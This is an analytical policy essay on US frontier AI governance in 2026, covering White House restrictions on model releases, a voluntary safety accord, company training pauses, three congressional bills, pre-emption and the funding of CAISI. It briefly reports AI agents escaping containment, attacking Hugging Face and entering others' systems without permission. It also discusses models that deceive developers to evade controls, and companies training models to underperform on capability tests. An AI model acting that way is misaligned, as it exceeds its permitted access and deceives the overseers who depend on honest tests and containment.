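OpenAI received no such letter, but in late June two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

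OpenAI agreed, although it said this was not how it preferred to release models. Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first. According to the announcement that Mayer Brown quotes, the partners' participation had only been "shared with the government". Only the first account clearly gives the government the power to refuse a customer.

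The administration lifted the limits by 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official then denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying OpenAI had never needed one.

The official was right about the law. But OpenAI made its choice two weeks after Lutnick had in effect taken a rival's models off the market, and a developer in that position may treat a request much like an order. A request also gives a court very little to review. Anthropic's customer could at least challenge a letter that stated legal grounds, while a customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have had to base a lawsuit on a conversation.

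David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, objected for a different reason, warning that restricting access to America's best models would undercut the strategy of winning a global AI race. A staged release lasting under two weeks would probably do little harm to America's position in that race. Uncertainty about when officials will step in could do more harm, because it keeps developers from promising customers a launch date.

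### The accord and the SI Force

Pressure on the administration grew over the summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta also reported an incident. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

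On 29 September, Trump signed a two-page accord with the heads of six companies: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build AI models, did not sign. No Chinese or European developer signed either.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. Staff would monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure it did not hack into other systems. A separate internal team would check that this monitoring worked. An outside auditor or evaluator would check it again, and an independent board committee would receive all the reports and see that the company fixed the problems. A company that did all this well would be much more likely to notice an escape like the one in July. However, the accord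 does not limit what a model may be able to do, and it lets the company decide whether to release it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

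The same day, Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The definition might determine which systems a later order covers, but the new name doesn't change the risks. By November, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

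Trump had told reporters that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that on 4 October he announced a smaller body, the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. It has four members and coordinates the federal government's work on AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, who in 2025 took charge of Pentagon research, the federal personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission respectively. They have access to the president and, between them, to much of the government, but none of them came from the body that tests models.

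### The deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the SI Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out what each company then agreed to do:

| What each company will do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
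| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent board members to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying that the meeting added heft to the accord. The meeting did make failure easier to see, because on 1 January a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor. But much of the wording is loose. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, and the standards due in January are their own. The auditors also have no date for finishing their work, so a company could meet the hiring deadline on 31 December and show its auditor nothing until the summer.

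A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The accord does not let the SI Force inspect a company, fine it or stop a release. The company might face bad press and an angry president, and after June every developer knows that an angry president can do real damage to its business.

### Pauses the companies chose themselves

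On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its frontier training now runs with no live internet connection and that its strongest models continually test the containment. After a halt order, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also began to require a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

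This was the company's second stop in about a month. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* reported that in August the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Airlines similarly ground a type of aircraft after a near miss. The stop is short, has a known cause, and ends when the engineers are satisfied. At OpenAI, the engineers work for the same company as the people who want to resume training.

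On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make its AI more capable.

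The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, modelled the effect of the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

A six-week delay could shrink to so little for several reasons. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so its staff can use the time, and perhaps the idle chips, to prepare a better training run. Its existing models can keep speeding up that research. Its rivals also haven't stopped, so the first dangerous model may come from one of them. If Anthropic made up all but one week of the lost time and accounted for a third of the industry's progress, the industry would fall behind by a third of a week, or about 2.3 days. These figures are only an illustration and aren't the forecasters' own.

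The estimate measures only postponement, but Amodei's stated aim was to make the next model safer. Six weeks of good security work could prevent theft of a model's weights even if dangerous abilities arrived almost on schedule. Outsiders can't judge whether the delay was worthwhile without knowing what Anthropic did with the time, which the company has no duty to disclose.

### Do promises last under competition?

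Sceptics of self-regulation argue that promises without penalties fail when keeping them becomes expensive. If one developer tests a model for three months and its rival releases after one, the rival has two extra months to win customers, and the careful developer will be tempted to test less next time. Amodei's worry that companies would drop their classifiers is one example of this concern.

There is some evidence for the sceptics' view. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years, with no external standard to stop it. The accord adds more commitments of the same kind, and it does not restrain developers that never signed.

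Defenders of voluntary measures can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic did stop work during an intense race, with no court or regulator forcing them. Anthropic also kept Mythos from general sale in April, though it could have made money selling it. Companies also have selfish reasons for caution, because an escaped model can lead to a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI, frighten away business customers, and bring another letter from the Commerce Department.

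Public promises can also become legally enforceable. If a large developer wrote the accord's four layers of control into its SB 53 safety framework and later abandoned them, California's Attorney General could sue. A company could avoid that risk by leaving the accord out of its framework. The Federal Trade Commission can bring cases against companies that deceive their customers, so it could act against a signatory that falsely advertised an independent audit.

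The reply is strong for measures that cost a company little. An internal safety team costs far less than a training run, and OpenAI's stop in September lasted 11 days. The reply is weaker when restraint is long or costly. About two months after restricting Mythos, Anthropic was selling Fable 5, having decided for itself that the added safeguards were good enough. Nobody yet knows whether a developer would hold back a finished model for a year while its rivals sold theirs.

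If all the leading developers paused together, none would lose ground to another. They would need a way to check on each other. They would probably also want the government's approval first, because rivals who agree to delay their products may violate antitrust law. The accord commits the six companies to meet regularly and set safety standards. They could discuss a joint pause at those meetings, but they have not agreed to one.

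The administration could also strengthen the accord. In February, the SI Force could publish which deadlines each company had met. Federal agencies could require an outside audit before buying a company's models, much as OpenAI suggested in its blueprint. Losing government contracts would hurt a company more than missing a deadline does now. The requirement could also apply to Microsoft and Amazon if they wanted to sell their own models to the government.

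### The danger of favouritism

A government that can block a model by private letter can use the same power to punish critics and reward friends. The events of June raise that suspicion. Anthropic received a binding order that shut out some of its own employees, while OpenAI received a request. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. The Straits Times reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump.

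There is an innocent explanation for the different treatment. Fable 5 was already on sale with a reported weakness in its safeguards, so it was too late to ask for a staged launch, while GPT-5.6 had not come out. The administration also restricted OpenAI despite the donations, and it eased the rule on Mythos 5 within two weeks. The evidence falls well short of proving favouritism. But the government did not publish its order to Anthropic or any standard by which it judged the two companies, so even officials who acted fairly would find it hard to prove that they had.

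Officials could also show favouritism in choosing trusted partners. The June order lets them help choose which organisations get the strongest tools for cyberdefence first, but it contains no selection criteria. A bank that missed out would not know whether it was unqualified or lacked political connections. Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on a partner's function. A regional electricity company, for example, could then show that it qualified.

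Independent testers could help by showing that a restriction rested on technical evidence. CAISI is the obvious choice, but its independence is in question. The White House recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. If CAISI now found that a model was dangerous, outsiders could not see the work behind the finding and would have reason to wonder who had asked for it.

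Supporters of the June restrictions can reply that a danger may arise before Congress has passed a law to deal with it. If the reports about Fable 5 were right, anyone with an account might soon have been able to use it to hack at an expert level, and Lutnick dealt with the problem in days. A judge can still strike down a restriction that goes too far, as Anthropic's customer has asked one to do. Just Security criticized the order's secrecy but thought that Commerce might have no option except one-off private directives unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules.

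This is a good reason to act quickly in an emergency, but not to keep the rules secret afterwards. Once officials have stopped a dangerous release, they have time to publish their reasons and apply the same test to every developer. Just Security called on Commerce to explain what threat it saw, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. A developer could then fix a model before release, and could complain with good reason if officials let a rival release a model with the same fault.

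Mayer Brown described a way to do part of this under existing export rules. Commerce could identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and list them in a holding category of its public control list, so that every developer would face the same threshold. ARI wants to go further and create a fair, clearly defined procedure for restricting a model, so that the consequences don't depend on "political whims". Even with a public listing, Commerce would still both write the rule and judge cases under it. The listing would also still rest on the disputed claim that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

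## What would the bills in Congress set up?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had published three proposals that would write the power to block a dangerous model into federal law. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Republican, wrote the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft.

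*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds a similar structure in all three bills. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. The administration blocked models in the summer through a private letter and an informal request, whereas these bills would give officials a standing procedure. The bills differ in who examines a model and what happens when nobody objects to it.

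### The three designs

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the bills. It relies on independent verification organisations and contains no binding federal safety standards. Much of how it would work is clearest in H.R. 9925, the version that Trahan introduced in July with Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. That bill used California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations but sorted developers by their spending on AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

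The FRONTIER Act would place stricter checks on developers in higher tiers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A large developer would also need an outsider with basic competence to certify that it was following its chosen framework. A licensed verification organisation would judge whether safety practices were good enough, but only at very large developers. This last requirement goes further than the Illinois audit.

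According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, July's bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether the auditing industry was still independent of the developers. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, and three of the bill's four kinds of incident involved no actual harm. A developer that lost control of a model might therefore have to report it even if nobody had been hurt, which California's SB 53 does not require.

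The MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system. It would also use independent verification organisations, but developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

They rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In November the sponsors promised civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,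 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

In the table, a dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues' comparison leaves open.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who regulates? | A new regulator in the Commerce Department; July's version put an Under Secretary for AI Security in charge | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI to limit growth in capabilities |
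| Who is covered? | In July's version, developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for the biggest spenders | Developers of advanced models; threshold — | Frontier developers; threshold — |
| Who tests? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Does release need approval? | No | Yes | Models must pass tests against government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
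| Who can stop a model? | The government; in July's version, the Commerce Secretary in an emergency | The government, including by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary, before release or in an emergency |
| Penalties | — | — | Civil penalties; amounts — |
| Appeals | — | — | The sponsors promise "due process" |
| Funding | — | — | — |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
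| When would it start? | July's version set 180-day deadlines for starting work on three sets of rules | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

Appeals matter when an official can keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market. Unless Congress provides otherwise, the Administrative Procedure Act lets a company challenge a final agency decision in federal court, where judges can strike down decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. The 2018 export law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June exempts decisions made under it from most of this review, so a developer might have better protection under a licensing law than it has now.

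The choice of the Commerce Department is also debatable. Commerce already houses CAISI, so the regulator would not have to start from nothing. But the department also exists to promote American business, and an official who wants American companies to win the AI race may be slow to stop one of them. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

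Other members would give the power to different agencies. A bipartisan bill from Rep. Ted Lieu would require companies to be able to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill revives the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047. Sen. Josh Hawley's bill would make developers send information about advanced systems to the Department of Energy before deployment. MeriTalk reports that a developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. That daily minimum equals the largest fine for one violation of SB 53. Over a year, it comes to $365 million, or 1.8 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

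### One model under each bill

Suppose a very large developer trains a model called Kestrel. Partway through training, its engineers notice that Kestrel has become good at virology. By the end, it can guide a graduate student through making a dangerous virus. It also writes excellent code, so the company wants to use it for its own research straight away.

Under the FRONTIER Act, training would go ahead. A verification organisation would already have judged the company's safety practices, perhaps months before Kestrel existed. The company would test the model under its own framework, add classifiers to block questions about viruses, publish its report and start selling, all without needing an official's approval. If the revised bill keeps July's emergency power, the Commerce Secretary could suspend Kestrel's development or deployment, but only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk.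 The company's lawyers could argue that a model that might help someone build a weapon next year is a grave danger but not an imminent one. The Secretary would also have to hear about the virology in time, most likely from the company or its verifier.

Under the MONITOR Act, Kestrel could not go on sale until the regulator approved it. If the verification organisation got past the classifiers, the regulator could withhold approval until the company fixed them. An overworked regulator would also delay safe models, since each would need explicit approval. OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, would allow a model's release if CAISI missed its deadline. But the MONITOR Act requires approval only for release, so the company might use Kestrel internally to write code for months before needing approval.

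The SAFE draft would involve officials earliest. Government evaluators would test Kestrel before the company used it in its own research, and again before release. The Secretary could block the release if Kestrel fell short of the government's standards, and could order the company to stop Kestrel if it became an immediate danger.

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see things the company's way. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at any one American nuclear plant. The SAFE evaluators would need a similar rule, particularly since many might hope to work for a developer later.

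Even the SAFE draft might not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had not yet deployed its experimental models, even internally. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, took up this problem soon after the attack and wanted new wording on how developers contain their models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). A rule that applied from the start of training would close the gap better than one that depends on whether a model has been deployed.

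### Limits on the growth of capabilities

Unlike the other two bills, the SAFE draft would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. CAISI could also make them "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models design and train their successors without people.

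The draft would have companies specify the bounds and obey them. A company might propose a high limit, so the power would have little effect unless CAISI could reject that limit and impose a lower one.

An official enforcing a limit on AI capabilities would first need a way to measure them. One candidate is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If a company's best model could handle 20-hour tasks in January, and the limit allowed one doubling every six months, its best model in July would be allowed to handle tasks of up to 40 hours.

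Such measurements are rough. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, for example, had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the law had capped the increase at 1.5 times, CAISI could not have proved a breach, and Anthropic could not have proved compliance. The company would also know which tests counted, so it could train its models to do poorly on them or leave a model slightly unfinished until the next period began.

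Inputs are easier to count. An official could check how many chips a company has, how long they run and how much of that time is spent training models. But companies keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If new methods tripled what a company could get from each chip in a year, a frozen supply of computing power would have the effect of one three times as large. To keep the limit equally strict, CAISI would have to keep lowering it, which would require measuring improvements in methods that companies guard closely.

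Human oversight is harder still, because a person can approve a decision without understanding it. If AI agents propose 500 experiments a day and one researcher approves them all in an eight-hour shift, each gets less than a minute of review. The company could still truthfully say that a human had approved every experiment. An official would need to know how long reviewers spend on each proposal, how often they reject one, and whether they notice mistakes. CAISI could test whether they notice mistakes by planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch.

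A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, could supply some of these measurements first. It would require CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop later models on their own, but it would not limit them, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Congress could pass the bill now and use the results to set the first limits under a law like SAFE.

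Despite these difficulties, the power would still be useful, though it would work best against large, visible jumps and poorly against gradual progress. A company that announced its models now ran its research with no human involved would plainly have crossed the line, as would one that tripled its training budget under a freeze. The power also covers a risk that tests of single models miss, since each new model can pass its own test while the company's overall progress becomes too fast for anyone to follow.

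### How pre-emption dropped out of the bills

The leading federal bill in June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the bill, a 269-page discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had helped persuade her, according to the Institute for Law & AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

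H.R. 9925, the shorter bill that followed in July, would still override state safeguards. Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, backed the bill, and Trahan called its support critical in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to overriding state safeguards and to giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The House sent the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September.

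Meanwhile, senators from both parties were negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Two days later, a coalition of advocacy groups sent the Senate a letter asking for binding government standards and for the states' right to go further. Public Knowledge signed the letter, two months after backing a bill that would have taken away much of that right. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Individual senators then proposed their own plans, including a framework from Sen. Maria Cantwell in October and Schiff's bill in December.

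In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had promised to revise the draft after the backlash. Anthropic's June framework had already made blocking powers optional, so the critics had some reason for suspicion.

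All three current proposals leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Leaving those laws in force may be why Obernolte, Trahan's Republican partner, has not joined the revised bill, although she says they are still talking.

### One national rule or fifty?

Supporters of pre-emption want companies to obey one set of rules. A supporter of H.R. 9925, quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the economic argument that consistent national standards support innovation better than fragmented state ones. It adds that the June draft would have left states largely free to regulate how people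 and businesses use AI.

This division rests on a good constitutional idea. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule on training also affects customers in Texas, who have no vote in California. The federal government also has the classified knowledge of weapons that a serious test may require. The argument about the cost of complying with different state laws is weaker, because the three laws are so alike.

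The states' defenders reply that Congress might remove working laws and put little in their place. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote to the Senate that Congress should not give up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". Recent events support them. Congress passed nothing on frontier AI in 2026, while California sued OpenAI over the July attack within four months. State enforcement would also provide some protection if a president told the Commerce Department to be lenient with a favoured company.

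But if the June draft had replaced state laws, it would have strengthened some protections as well as weakening others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft with the California and New York laws and found that it did not require actual harm before an event counted as a critical safety incident. It would also have counted a catastrophe that built up over several incidents, which the state laws exclude. However, it left out models that deceive their developers to get around controls, and it entirely exempted companies with $50 million or less in revenue.

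A federal minimum that states can exceed keeps the best of both sets of rules but duplicates some paperwork. Congress could reduce the paperwork without overriding state laws. SB 53 already lets California accept a report made under an equivalent federal standard, and other states could copy that clause. A company would then file one report, and each state could still demand more or go to court. Pre-emption makes more sense for a rule that two governments can't sensibly apply at once. For example, if the MONITOR Act's regulator had approved Kestrel and a state had banned it, the developer would need to know which decision applied.

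### Regulating the developer as a whole

Most rules in these bills apply to a model at a particular moment, such as its release. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes regulating companies based on traits such as their annual spending on AI research and development, instead of the computing power used for each model.

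They thought computing thresholds would become less reliable. A developer can now improve a model a great deal after the main training run, or by giving it more time to work on an answer, so a model below the threshold may be more dangerous than one above it. Many of the risks also come from how a company behaves. An inspector of the whole company could ask who there may use Kestrel, how well the company guards the model's weights, and whether anyone monitors the agents that run experiments at night. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's controls as well as its individual loans.

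Spending thresholds exempt small companies, but they would also miss a small company with a dangerous model. A firm that spent $50 million copying the abilities of a rival's model might come close to the frontier and still have no obligations to the regulator. A large company might also try to stay under the threshold by moving its research into affiliates, so the law would have to combine their spending, as the state laws already do for revenue.

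The two approaches work better together. The July FRONTIER Act combined them, with a computing threshold for basic duties and spending tiers for heavier ones. The SAFE draft's limits on growth also have to apply to a company as a whole, because a single model has no rate of growth. A regulator would still need the power to stop a particular model, since officials would rarely close an entire company over one dangerous product.

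### The prospects after the elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. The current bills will lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI.

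Committees also affect which bill advances, regardless of who controls the agenda. H.R. 9925 had to go before both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and each could rewrite it or leave it alone. Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce, which may help her bill against its rivals. The SAFE sponsors say they are working with the committees that would handle their bill. Members who agree that the government should be able to block a model could still lose a year arguing over whether private organisations or federal staff should test it.

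The president can also veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes. In early December, the three proposals had only one Republican backer among them, who supported SAFE. Trump has preferred voluntary commitments to licensing. His administration also opposes state regulation of AI, so a bill that leaves state laws in place gives him another reason to veto it. In the bills' favour, his officials have already restricted models from two developers, and a statute would give them firmer legal ground to do so again. Sponsors could also attach their text to a defence or spending bill that he would be reluctant to veto.

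If Trump signed the SAFE Act on 1 July 2027, the measures that take effect after 18 months would begin on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before his term ends, so the next president's officials would run most of the system. But Trump's Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, and could use it for a year and a half before the government's safety standards and evaluators were in place. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring the Secretary to publish the reasons for each emergency order and by making the order expire after, say, 30 days unless a judge extends it.

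## Would a regulator have the staff, the knowledge and the time?

All three bills in Congress would need experts from the day they took effect, whether to license verification organisations, approve releases or work inside AI companies. The new regulator would probably recruit first from CAISI, which already tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people think CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But it has very little money, and no developer or official has a legal duty to listen to it.

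### The bodies that test models now

Congress gave CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), $1.85 billion for 2026. Only $10 million of that was for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House asked for full funding. A loan from a federal technology fund brings CAISI's total to about $15 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees and leave nothing for computing power.

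IFP estimated that CAISI needs $26 million a year to run basic tests, and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, but prepared that request before Mythos appeared. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that CAISI would benefit from more resources, as FedScoop (2026) reported. House members tried in June to write a larger sum into a bill on CAISI, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million.

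By its own account, Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year (about $89 million) and more than 100 technical staff. In October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money seems to make a difference. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their summer models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart, CAISI, although both companies are American.

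The British institute can't block a model either. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. It depends on developers' goodwill for early access, and might lose some of it if it could also punish them. Skilled testers can have accidents too. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) lists the British institute with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the organisations that disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents last summer.

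The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. The Commission counted more than 125 staff there in 2025, but many of them promote AI research or work on other parts of the AI Act. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) says the office struggles to hire experts, and urges the EU to cut delays and resist pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
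|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $15 million, including a loan | £66 million, with more promised | Part of the European Commission's budget | Roughly $950 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British institute's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work | Roughly 2,800 |
| Legal power over developers or operators | None | None | Can demand documents, test models and impose fines | Licenses reactors and can shut them down |

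A serious AI regulator could be small by federal standards, because there are only about five frontier developers. The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, has more than 40,000 employees, but most of them run air traffic control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a fairer comparison. Its budget is about $10 million for each of the 94 US power reactors, and some of that money goes to other work, such as overseeing radioactive materials in hospitals. CAISI has $3 million for each frontier developer now and would have nearly $17 million under IFP's larger budget.

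A regulator would be tiny compared with the companies. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*. Those figures imply costs of about $17.6 billion, so Anthropic spends an amount equal to CAISI's annual budget in under two hours.

More money would not give CAISI influence. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted the model in June, but Transformer found that the tests had little effect on the decision, which White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders fought over. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior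 CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some people think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money, as ABC News noted, but it would deepen doubts about CAISI's independence.

### Fees, special hiring and secondments

In December 2025, NIST advertised a job for an AI research scientist at CAISI, paying $120,579 to $195,200 a year (*Apply on USAJobs*). Federal pay scales stop at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, and industry pays even middling AI specialists far more. At the extreme, Bullock (2026) mentions offers from Meta of $1 billion or more, enough to fund CAISI for more than 60 years.

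Developers could pay for their regulator through fees, as nuclear operators do. The law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all its budget from the organisations it regulates. If five developers split IFP's $84 million equally, each would owe $16.8 million, which Anthropic spends in a little over two hours.

The levy would make the regulator somewhat dependent on the companies. If one of the five stopped paying because the regulator had shut it down, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income. Companies that pay also expect something in return. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and in exchange the agency agreed to target times for reviewing drugs, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. Congress could reduce the dependence by fixing the levy in law and guaranteeing the regulator's budget, however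 much the levy raised.

IFP also favours a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. Donations are worse than fees in this respect because a company can stop giving when it dislikes a test result.

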